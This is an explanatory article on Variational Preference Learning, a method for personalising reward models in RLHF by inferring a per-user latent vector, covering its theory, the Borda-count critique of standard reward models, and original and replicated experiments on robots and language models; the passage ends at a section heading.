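# Variational Preference Learning: inferring individual preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback

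## Why a single reward model fails when people disagree

Variational Preference Learning (VPL) is a method for training AI systems to serve people whose preferences differ. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a change to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main way of fitting chatbots to human preferences. Ordinary RLHF learns one set of preferences and applies it to everybody. VPL instead uses a few of a user's choices between pairs of outputs to infer a vector that represents whatever shapes their taste, then scores new outputs for that user.

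In RLHF, a person, usually a paid annotator, reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. Engineers collect thousands of these choices and use them to fit a reward model, a function that gives higher scores to responses people tend to prefer. The chatbot then produces responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The same method works for robots, with physical states or movements in place of text.

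Annotators supply choices and the reward model supplies numbers, so the method needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry–Luce (BTL) model:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the reward of response A. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps matter, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*).

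Suppose a prompt has a detailed response, A, and a concise one, B, and 60% of users always prefer A while 40% always prefer B. A single reward model fits these preferences best when it predicts a 0.6 chance of choosing A, which puts the reward gap between A and B at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. More data will only make the estimate of this gap more precise. A chatbot that maximises this reward gives everyone A, including the 40% of users who always prefer B.

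In practice, engineers add a penalty for drifting away from the chatbot's starting behaviour, but this changes the result very little. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a chatbot that starts out producing A and B equally often, the optimum is to produce A about 58 times as often as B, or 98% of the time. Copying the split in the population would not help either. A chatbot that gave A at random six times in ten would match the user's wish only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always giving A would match it 60% of the time, which is the best a chatbot can do without knowing who is asking.

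### Disagreement and noise

The single reward model is exactly right for some populations. Suppose all users are alike and each picks A with probability 0.6 every time, because the two responses are close and people waver. The choices again come out 60% for A and the fitted gap is again 0.41, but the users have no individual differences to personalise for.

If each person labels the comparison once, nobody can tell the two populations apart, because both choose A 60% of the time, however many people answer. If each person labels it twice, the two answers match 100% of the time in the first population and 52% of the time in the second.

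Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove the general version in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. The rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, measures only lasting disagreement. In the example, this is 48% for the first population (48% minus 0%) and 0% for the second (48% minus 48%).

A 60% vote for A could also arise if 20% of users firmly prefer A and the other 80% have no preference but choose at random because the form requires an answer. Repeat questions alone can't establish whether this is happening. The form has to let users abstain so that we can measure how many have no preference.

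Indifference of this kind may be common. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants accepted or rejected each of three responses to a prompt separately, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. Chua and colleagues read this as evidence of several valid cultural viewpoints, which seems too strong. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each judgment had independently had a 65% chance of acceptance, the figure would still be near 80%. The study does support the simpler point that people often find more than one answer acceptable, which a forced choice hides.

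*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that anonymous labels are not enough to consistently estimate how much rewards vary across users, but that pairs of labels from the same person are, even when the two labels concern different comparisons. VPL relies on this kind of data, so it needs several labels from each user.

Another approach is to ask people to choose among three responses instead of two. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population where half the users have one set of tastes and the other half have the exact reverse. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody had a preference. With three responses, the opposed groups mostly pick the two extremes, whereas indifferent people would pick each response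 a third of the time. If the reward is linear (a weighted sum of known features of the response) and the questions are varied enough, one such choice per person is enough to recover the distribution of tastes in the population, though it would not reveal much about any one person.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the wider problem "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is the obvious example, but hidden context also includes the criterion the annotator had in mind and human error.

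The paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. If, for illustration, 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, showing it gives an average benefit of 1.2 units per user. But 80% of the choices go against showing it, so the reward model gives lower scores to responses that mention the grant.

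Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a BTL reward model ranks responses by Borda count, an old voting rule, rather than by average benefit. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other responses. The result holds because, at the best fit, a response's total predicted wins must equal its total observed wins, apart from a small correction for regularisation that does not change the order. Predicted wins rise with reward, so the response with more observed wins gets the higher reward.

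This is majority rule when there are only two responses, but it can behave strangely with three. Suppose the 60/40 population also considers a response C, and the 60% rank the responses A, B, C while the 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both B and C head to head, but the fitted reward is highest for B because B wins so often against C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known faults that RLHF inherits from the Borda count.

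So the winner depends on which other responses are in the data. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user, in which raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% flips the order of the other two. They checked 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys and found that changing how often each option appears could alter the Borda ranking in 20% of them. They mainly analyse direct preference optimization, a variant of RLHF that skips the separate reward model, but the ranking result is the same with one. They also show that the rule can pick a response hardly anyone is keen on. If some users strongly prefer long summaries, others strongly prefer short ones, and a third group slightly prefers medium ones, the medium summary can win.

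The Borda count is sometimes an acceptable outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the BTL ranking agrees with the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. They also note that the Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students but could protect against a small group with extreme and dangerous views. But they prove that, in general, comparisons with hidden context do not contain enough information for any algorithm to recover the ranking by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

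Their own proposal is Distributional Preference Learning (DPL). Instead of one number per response, DPL predicts a distribution of rewards, meant to cover the range of values that different people or criteria would assign. One version predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for each response, and models the choice as

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version is categorical. It fixes a row of evenly spaced reward values and predicts a probability for each.

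Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on chatbot comparisons in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They did not give DPL the criterion used for each pair. In the mean-and-variance version, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in reward on the helpfulness half and 77% on the harmlessness half, but only 53% on the two combined, so the method detected that information was missing. The distributions also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful output. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25.1% of these prompts. Categorical DPL, scoring each response by the low end of its distribution, did so on 13.4%, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was only 2 points lower.

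DPL can't predict what a given user wants, because it takes the response as input and nothing about the person. In the 60/40 example, it returns the same two distributions for a user who loves detail and one who loves brevity. Those distributions may show that A is divisive, but they can't show that a particular user is in the 40%. Poddar and colleagues give this as their main reason for going beyond DPL. DPL also treats the rewards of A and B as independent draws, so it loses the fact that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B. And because it trains on anonymous labels, lasting disagreement and momentary wavering both widen its distributions in the same way.

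### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual labels behind two datasets of chatbot comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, each with about three to five annotators per pair. Annotators picked opposite sides on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where everyone's preference was slight.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have more than one cause.

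| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The remaining categories concern refusals. A task is underspecified when both responses answer a reasonable reading of the prompt, such as a request to "pretend you are a postgresql server". Zhang and colleagues attribute more than 75% of disagreements at least partly to underspecified prompts or style, and conclude that individual taste explains most of the disagreement. Standard reward models did not reflect this disagreement, since they predicted similar reward gaps between responses whether annotators agreed or disagreed.

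This is good evidence that the disagreements have sensible explanations, but weaker evidence that they are stable. The researchers inferred the causes from reading the texts, and no annotator judged the same pair twice. Someone who chose the shorter answer might well choose the longer one on another day.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, think this happens often. They cite sixty years of survey research showing that people readily answer questions they have no opinion on, and often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In PRISM, a dataset where people score chatbot responses from 1 to 100, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues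 examined 44 cases where an annotator's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 57% of them the annotator had no real preference.

The 57% figure is a share of cases that the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so it is weak evidence about labels in general. Across all 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same PRISM annotator had scored, the two scores differed by 15 points or more in about 20% of pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, 71% of ratings stayed within 15 points when a prompt was reworded without changing its meaning. Most of these ratings were therefore fairly steady, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences where one response is clearly better.

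More worryingly, they found that the inconsistency skews ratings in one direction. The less consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale, a bias that averaging over more people would not cancel. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Both datasets use ratings, whereas RLHF mostly uses choices between two responses. For choices, the closest equivalent to the two-label test is a small check in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again. They picked the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a very small sample, but if these figures are close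 to typical, a single label is an unreliable measure of what its author prefers, and a label recording a slight preference is barely informative.

Asking annotators the same question again will not reveal whether they interpret it differently. When asked which response is more helpful, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each will answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues would fix the instructions in such a case rather than personalise the chatbot, but a method that uses only the annotators' choices will infer two kinds of user.

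## How VPL infers a user's preferences and acts on them

An ordinary reward model computes r(s), the reward of an outcome s, such as a chatbot's response or a robot's position. VPL adds a second input and computes r(s, z), where the user variable z is a vector that VPL infers for each user. Nobody observes z or decides in advance what its numbers mean. In the robot experiments, z has 8, 16 or 32 numbers.

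The choice rule is the BTL rule with z added:

P(A over B | z) = sigmoid(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

Two users with different z can now have opposite preferences without the model treating either user's preferences as noise. Poddar and colleagues infer a user's z from a context set, a handful of comparisons that the user has already labelled.

### Inferring a type from a few choices

An invented example shows what the ideal inference looks like. Half of all users prefer dogs to cats, the other half prefer cats to dogs, and everybody answers true to type 90% of the time. Before a user has answered anything, the probability that they are a dog type is 0.5. This is the prior. The user then picks a text about dogs over a text about cats. Dog types do this 90% of the time and cat types 10%, so Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of a dog type as

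0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

A second dog choice raises the probability that the user is a dog type to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. If the second choice had been a cat, the probability would have returned to 0.5. A question on which both types agree, such as birds or rabbits, doesn't change the probability, because either answer is as likely from a dog type as from a cat type.

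The posterior then determines the prediction. After the user chooses dogs once, the chance that they choose dogs again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and after two such choices it is 0.89. A shared reward model would still predict a 0.5 chance, however many questions this user answered.

### The encoder and its training

With two types, Bayes' rule needs a sum of two terms. VPL's z is continuous, so the sum becomes an integral over every possible z:

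P(choices) = ∫ p(z) × P(choice 1 | z) × P(choice 2 | z) × … dz

A neural network computes the probabilities inside the integral, so the integral has no closed-form solution. Approximating it on a grid with ten points per dimension would take 10³² evaluations for a 32-dimensional z, and these would have to be repeated for every user and after every change to the reward model.

VPL instead trains an encoder, a network that takes in a context set and outputs the mean μ and spread σ of a normal distribution over z. This distribution approximates the posterior. The technique is called amortised variational inference because the heavy computation happens once, in training, and each new user then needs only a single pass through the encoder. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns rewards from several types of feedback, uses the same technique.

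The encoder and the reward model train together to maximise

average of log P(choice | z) − β × KL(encoder's distribution ‖ prior)

The average is taken over values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution, and it is high when those values make the user's actual choices probable. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution for this user differs from the prior, which is the same for all users. With β = 1, the expression cannot exceed the log-probability of the choices, which the integral would have given. Training can therefore increase this lower bound instead.

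One training step of the paper's Algorithm 1 goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of labelled comparisons from one user.
2. Run the encoder on the batch to get μ and σ.
3. Draw z = μ + σ × ε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution.
4. Attach z to every outcome in the batch and compute the rewards.
5. Convert the reward gaps into choice probabilities and compute the loss, which is minus the log-probability of what the user chose.
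6. Add β times the KL divergence.
7. Adjust both networks to reduce the total.

The formula in step 3, which *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) gives explicitly, makes z a smooth function of μ and σ. Without it, the loss would give the encoder no gradient to learn from.

Suppose z is a single number, the prior is a standard normal, the encoder returns μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, and the sampled noise is −0.4. Then z = 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.6. If the reward model scores the dog text at 1.5 and the cat text at −0.3 for this z, the predicted chance that the user chooses dogs is sigmoid(1.8) = 0.86. The user chose dogs, so the prediction loss is 0.15. The KL divergence is 0.64. With β = 0.1, the total loss is about 0.22, much lower than the 0.69 a model would get by ignoring the user and predicting 50%. With β = 1, the total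 is 0.79, so ignoring the user would give a lower loss.

Even if users never deviated from their type, identifying which of two equally common types a user belongs to would add at least 0.69 (ln 2) to the KL divergence on average, and it would lower the loss on each predicted choice by at most 0.69. Using z therefore lowers the total loss only if β is below 1 or if one z helps to predict several choices. The objective as Poddar and colleagues write it has one KL term at full weight and one predicted choice, so using z would not lower the total loss in this example. Algorithm 1 predicts a whole batch with one z, which helps if the code adds up the losses but not if it averages them. In the robot experiments, β moves between 0 and 1 on a schedule that repeats every quarter of training. Too strong a pull towards the prior can cause posterior collapse, where the encoder gives every user the same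 distribution and the reward model ignores z.

The algorithm and the written objective also differ in which choices the model predicts. In the objective, the model predicts a new choice by the same user, while in Algorithm 1 as printed, it predicts the same choices it has just encoded. Predicting new choices gives the better training signal, because a z that merely stored the user's answers would not help.

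### Choosing which questions to ask

Some questions reveal more about a user than others, as the two-type example shows. Before a user has answered anything, both answers to the dog/cat question are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the user's type would reduce it only to 0.47 bits, because people give the answer that matches their type 90% of the time. The difference, about 0.53 bits, is the information gain, which measures how much the answer is expected to reveal about the type. The birds/rabbits question has zero gain because knowing the type does not make the answer easier to predict. Repeating the dog/cat question after one dog answer gains only 0.21 bits.

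To apply this to z, Poddar and colleagues draw many candidate sets of 2 to 8 questions from the dataset, consider every possible pattern of answers to each set (4 patterns for two questions, 256 for eight), and keep the set whose answers would reveal the most about z. They do this once, after training, so every new user gets the same questions regardless of their answers.

To keep the calculation simple, VPL treats all patterns of answers as equally likely. This could go wrong on questions that everyone answers the same way. If nobody in the training data preferred rabbits to birds, the encoder's output for that answer is arbitrary, and a large arbitrary shift in z would be mistaken for information about the user's preferences.

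In the paper's test, chosen questions still worked better than random ones. The main text reports that half as many were needed for equal performance, but the appendix reports that about 2 chosen questions did as well as about 8 random ones in the same experiment, which is a quarter as many. Either saving would matter a lot to a user who has to answer the questions before getting any benefit.

### From rewards to behaviour

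VPL trains a single policy (the rule that maps situations to actions) that takes z as an input, so a robot can adapt its behavior to each user. Training a separate policy for each user would be slow. The robot experiments use implicit Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that works from recorded data without new trial and error. For each recorded trajectory, the training code draws a z from the prior and labels every step with the reward r(s, z). The policy learns from all the labeled trajectories together. At deployment, the user labels a few comparisons, the encoder infers z, and the policy runs with that z, with no retraining.

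The KL term keeps the encoder's values of z for real users close to the prior. The policy trains only on values of z drawn from the prior, so without this term it could receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. Poddar and colleagues also found that training worked better and was more stable when the prior's mean and spread were learnable.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses VPL's full design of encoder, reward and policy to learn robot skills from a crowd's preferences.

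Training one policy for everybody creates a problem, because the scale of the learned rewards can vary greatly with z. If rewards range over 10 units for one user and 1,000 for another, the second user dominates the training. Poddar and colleagues illustrate this with two states whose rewards could equally be 100 and 50 or 50 and 0. But the gap is 50 in both cases, so the example shows a shift in the rewards, not a change of scale.

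The scale drifts because the simulated users never make mistakes. In the maze experiment, a user always prefers the state closer to their goal. A reward gap of 5 gives the right choice a probability of 99.3% and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%, so a larger gap always fits slightly better. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), who add noise to their scripted users in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, note that a logistic rule becomes error-free only when its scale goes to infinity. If people chose the better state 90% of the time, the best-fitting gap would be finite, at ln 9 or about 2.2. Real users might therefore cause less of this drift, although the scale would then depend on how consistently each person answers.

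To correct for differences in reward scale between users, VPL replaces a state's raw reward with its average probability of being preferred to 1,000 states sampled from the recorded data, given the user's latent variable z. For example, if three states have rewards of 0, 5 and 10 for one user and 0, 500 and 1,000 for another, averaging each state's probability of being preferred to all three, itself included, gives 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83 for both users.

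Poddar and colleagues call this version VPL + SPO, after Self-Play Preference Optimization. That method, from *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), rewards a trajectory by the share of other trajectories it beats. The VPL + SPO reward is also a Borda count, but it is computed within one user, so it doesn't mix people with opposite tastes. It still depends on which states are in the sample, and when the gaps between states are large, it reflects little more than a state's rank.

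On the maze task, VPL + SPO beat the other scalings tested. Dividing by the mean reward for each z worked very badly, which makes sense because the BTL rule leaves the mean arbitrary. Dividing by the maximum reward worked tolerably, and it did about as well as VPL + SPO on the Ravens task described below.

### Tests on simulated robots

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on four control tasks. All of the users were simulated.

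| Task | What the robot does | How users differ |
|---|---|---|
| Maze-Navigation | Moves a point through a maze | 2 or 10 preferred goals |
| Ravens-Manipulation | Places a box on a table | 2 preferred spots |
| Habitat-Rearrange | Puts a bowl away in a home | 5 or 100 rankings of five places |
| Habitat-Tidy | Sorts kitchen objects | By material or by function |

The baselines were a shared BTL reward model and both versions of DPL. VPL was also compared with an oracle that had access to each user's true rewards. The main comparison used five random seeds, and VPL had a higher success rate than every baseline on every task. In the two-goal maze it came close to the oracle, while the baseline policies headed for the wrong place. On Ravens the baselines chose between the two spots at random. On Habitat-Tidy they handled the objects that both kinds of user would put in the same place, but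 applied one sorting rule to the rest. VPL also outperformed the baselines with ten goals in the maze and with 100 users in Habitat-Rearrange. *Personalizing RLHF with Variational Preference Learning*, an undated student replication, also found that VPL recovered conflicting rewards better than BTL.

These results show that z carried information about the simulated users, since the policy had no other input indicating where a user wanted the bowl. They are weaker evidence that VPL is a good way to extract that information, because the BTL and DPL baselines don't receive the context set. With two equally common goals, those baselines can satisfy at most half of the users. Comparing VPL with a simpler method that had access to the same answers would have been a harder test.

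The amount of information needed was also small. Telling two goals apart takes 1 bit, and telling ten apart takes 3.3 bits. Even in the run with 100 users, the robot only has to work out which of five places ranks highest, because it puts the bowl where the inferred reward is highest.

Accuracy on Habitat-Tidy rose with the number of queries in the context set. Some questions concern objects that all users would put in the same place, and a short context set may contain only questions of this kind. If half of the possible questions distinguished the two types of user, a set of two random questions would include at least one useful question 75% of the time, and a set of eight would do so 99.6% of the time.

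### Retests by other groups

VPL performed much worse in later tests on control tasks. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) compared it with a shared reward model and with their own method, P3L, which finds the main directions along which preferences vary and weights them for each new user. Each simulated user cared about one objective, such as driving fast or opening the microwave. The table shows how accurately each method predicted new choices, averaged over users and five seeds. The P3L column is for the version that, like VPL, uses information about which labels came from the same person.

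| Task | Shared reward | VPL | P3L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (3 users) | 70.2% | 66.7% | 84.9% |
| Reaching (4 users) | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.0% |
| Humanoid (5 users) | 76.3% | 74.9% | 88.3% |
| Kitchen (2 users) | 50.0% | 50.4% | 100% |
| Kitchen (3 users) | 53.2% | 51.4% | 84.1% |
| Kitchen (4 users) | 55.3% | 51.7% | 78.4% |

VPL gained nothing from its context sets here, and the results from the two-user kitchen suggest why. VPL's accuracy for each user varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 39 points, yet the average over the two users stayed near 50%. This would happen if each training run learned one user's preferences and applied them to both, raising accuracy for one user and lowering it equally for the other. A reward model that ignores z would behave this way, and Kalra and colleagues report posterior collapse on the humanoid and kitchen tasks.

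They shrank the context set to avoid it. On the humanoid task, this left one comparison per user, which can't identify one of five users because one answer carries at most 1 bit and the choice among five needs 2.3 bits. P3L used 250 comparisons per user on the same task. VPL still did poorly on the reaching task with larger context sets of up to 600 comparisons. They had to train a new model for each size because the encoder in this version of VPL accepts only a fixed number of comparisons.

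VPL's policies did slightly better than expected from its reward accuracy. In the four-user kitchen, they completed the user's preferred task 10% of the time, compared with 0% for the shared reward and 66% for P3L.

Kalra and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their setup differs from the original in ways that may have hurt VPL. Users compared whole trajectories instead of single states, and training used between 100 and 2,400 comparisons per task, whereas Poddar and colleagues used 5,000 sets of comparisons for the maze and 10,000 for Ravens. The encoder has to learn from examples how users' answers relate to their tastes, and a few hundred comparisons may be too few. But P3L managed with the same data, so the data did contain the necessary information.

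Kim and colleagues also adapted VPL as a baseline for their own method, which sorts users into a few groups and trains one policy for each group. They used four simulated walking and running tasks and 30 scripted users, each of whom labelled 50 or 100 short clips as good or bad. Policies for three or five groups consistently satisfied users better than VPL's did. They attribute this to z being "underidentified", meaning that each user gave too few labels to determine it. That may be right, but VPL was designed to learn from comparisons, and 30 users is also very few for teaching an encoder how people differ.

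## Whether the inferred variable works in language models

A comparison in the robot experiments was a pair of short lists of numbers, whereas a chatbot comparison is a prompt with two responses that may each be hundreds of words long. A context set holds up to eight comparisons, so Poddar and colleagues adapted VPL to text by compressing each comparison before the encoder combines them.

1. A pretrained language model reads a prompt followed by one response. Its internal vector at the last token (a word or part of a word) becomes the embedding, a numerical summary of the text.
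2. A small network called the pair encoder takes the embeddings of the chosen and the rejected response, in that order, and returns one vector for the comparison.
3. An attention layer, which can handle context sets of different sizes, combines these vectors and returns μ and σ.
4. The code draws z from this distribution and joins it to the embedding of a new response. Another small network turns the two into a reward.

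Here z has 512 numbers when the language model is GPT-2 and 1,024 when it is Llama-2-7B.

To save computation, the code embeds the context set once and keeps those embeddings frozen. The language model that processes the new response is fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The paper is unclear about which texts each step applies to, but the notes on a reimplementation in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) specify this.

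Each labelled comparison appears four or eight times in the training data, each with a different context set from the same user. Poddar and colleagues found this essential for learning a good encoder. Presumably the repetition makes it harder to memorise which context set goes with which answer, and leaves the user's taste as all that the context sets share.

### The simulated users

Poddar and colleagues had no large dataset of real people with diverse preferences, so they made their own. For the Pets dataset, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. Both types of user like birds most and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs, so they disagree on only one of the six possible pairings. The context set contains one to four dog/cat choices, and since the simulated users never make mistakes, one choice is enough to identify a user's type.

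The other two test sets come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 pairs of chatbot responses. GPT-4 scored every response for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user is assigned one of these attributes and always picks the response that scores higher on it.

UF-P-2 has two user types, one for helpfulness and one for honesty. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two types agreed or either was undecided, which left about 4,000 pairs labelled by each type. UF-P-4 has one user type for each of the four attributes. They removed the pairs on which all four types agreed and then each type's ties, which left about 7,500 pairs per type. Two or three types can still agree on a pair in UF-P-4, so some context questions give little information about which type is answering.

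### The original results

The table shows how often each reward model gave the higher score to the response the user had chosen. The GPT-2 figures are averages over three seeds, while the Llama-2 figures come from one.

| Test set | BTL | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, dog/cat pairs only (GPT-2) | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs (GPT-2) | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| UF-P-2 (GPT-2) | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
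| UF-P-4 (GPT-2) | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |
| UF-P-2 (Llama-2-7B) | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |

Baselines score low on UF-P-2 because Poddar and colleagues built it only from pairs where users who value helpfulness prefer one response and users who value honesty prefer the other. On every pair, a model with no information about the user is right for one type of user and wrong for the other, so it scores about 50% however well it evaluates text. The 25-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much VPL would improve an ordinary chatbot, whose users agree about many responses.

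The result does show that z carried information about the user, because VPL could not have reached 75% without it. A robustness test supports this. At test time, Poddar and colleagues flipped some of the answers in the context sets and changed nothing else. With 25% of answers flipped, VPL still beat the baselines, and larger context sets made it more robust. With 50% flipped, the answers contain no information about the user, and VPL's accuracy fell to that of BTL. VPL's advantage therefore came from the users' answers rather than another difference between the networks.

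Tolerating 25% noise is less impressive when there are only two types to tell apart. If a model could tell which response in each pair was more helpful, a majority vote over eight answers would identify the right type 93% of the time, and two answers would be enough to do so 75% of the time.

They also trained both models on only the honesty users in UF-P-4. BTL scored 77.04% and VPL 77.16%, so adding z did no harm when there were no differences between users to learn. The test also gives a rough idea of how accurate a reward model can be on UF-P-4 when it doesn't have to infer the user's type. If the other three attributes are about as predictable as honesty, perfect identification might allow about 77% accuracy. VPL's improvement over BTL, from 53.5% to 61.5%, would then be only about a third of what is possible.

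### Limits of the original tests

As in the robot experiments, only VPL received the users' answers, so the table can't show whether VPL uses them well. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) tests a simpler method on the released UF-P-4 data. The method learns a shared set of features and fits a new set of weights to each user's answers. It averaged 61.61%, against VPL's 61.49%, though the two evaluation procedures were not identical.

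The context questions came from a small fixed pool of 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama-2. Poddar and colleagues list this as a limitation and compare the pool to a survey from which a new user answers a few questions. A fixed pool makes the encoder's task much easier. With 16 questions that always divide two types of user, the encoder could memorise which answer belongs to which type without learning anything general about helpfulness or honesty. High accuracy would then be little evidence that VPL could infer a user's taste from whatever comparisons came up in conversation.

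Surprisingly, the paper's list of settings gives the KL weight β as 0 on UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, and 0.0001 on Pets. With β at 0, training does not penalize the encoder for departing from the prior. As the earlier worked example showed, a strong penalty can make the loss lower when the model ignores the user, and setting β to 0 removes that incentive. But it also removes most of what makes the method variational. Random noise in z usually makes predictions worse, so without the penalty the encoder can shrink σ to almost nothing, leaving z as an ordinary learned summary of the user's answers.

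This affects two other parts of VPL. VPL chooses informative questions by using σ to measure uncertainty about the user, but σ no longer measures it. And if a policy is trained on values of z drawn from the prior, those values may not include any like the ones inferred for real users.

The second problem did not come up because Poddar and colleagues trained only reward models in their language experiments, not a language-model policy. The experiments therefore don't show that users would receive better responses. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) later trained such a policy with direct preference optimization, placing a VPL-style user vector at the start of the model's input. The vector worked well on personal questions, but the paper suggests this may be because it used 16 labelled pairs per user, while the other methods used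 two or four.

### Posterior collapse in a retest

In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) retrained VPL on two newer models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found posterior collapse, where the reward model ignores z. Kalra and colleagues also reported this failure on some robot tasks.

One way they detected it was to reverse every choice in a user's context set and run the encoder again. An encoder that has learned something about preferences should give this opposite user a different μ. On Pets with the 3B model, the new μ was roughly the old one with its signs reversed, while σ hardly changed. In the 8B run they show, μ and σ were the same before and after the reversal. Even so, VPL averaged 75.3% on Pets with the 8B model, compared with 60.7% for BTL, so it probably hadn't lost all information about the user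 in the runs behind that average.

Another check was to replace a user's z with random noise from the prior. In the collapsed runs, this barely changed the probability the model assigned to the user's choices.

The third measure is active units, the percentage of z's 1,024 dimensions that vary across the evaluation data. Kim and Kim counted a dimension as active if the variance of its mean exceeded 0.005. A score of 0% means the encoder's output was practically the same for everyone.

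The table gives accuracy at β = 3 × 10⁻⁶, averaged over three seeds. SPL is their own method, Swap-guided Preference Learning.

| Test set and model | BTL | DPL | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2, 3B | 62.3% | 62.2% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| UF-P-2, 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| UF-P-4, 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| UF-P-4, 8B | 57.4% | 57.7% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

On UF-P-4, VPL had 0% active units with both models at all three values of β tested, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. SPL did 4 to 5 points better on the same data, so the context sets contained usable information.

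On UF-P-2, about 90% of VPL's units were active at the β used in the table, but VPL was no more accurate than BTL. Active units show only that the encoder's output varies. It might vary with the topics of the context questions, for example, and the reward model might not use it either way. A high count of active units rules out the most complete form of collapse, but it is not evidence that z describes the user's preferences.

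Kim and Kim suggest two causes. First, choices between long texts are noisy and hard to compress, so z is unreliable early in training and the reward model learns not to use it. Second, the reward model already receives the full prompt and response, from which it can predict many choices without information about the user.

The BTL rule adds another difficulty, because z has no effect on the prediction if it raises both rewards equally. Until the reward model learns how z changes the value of particular kinds of response, z can't improve any prediction, and the encoder gets almost no useful signal from the prediction loss.

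### Swap-guided Preference Learning

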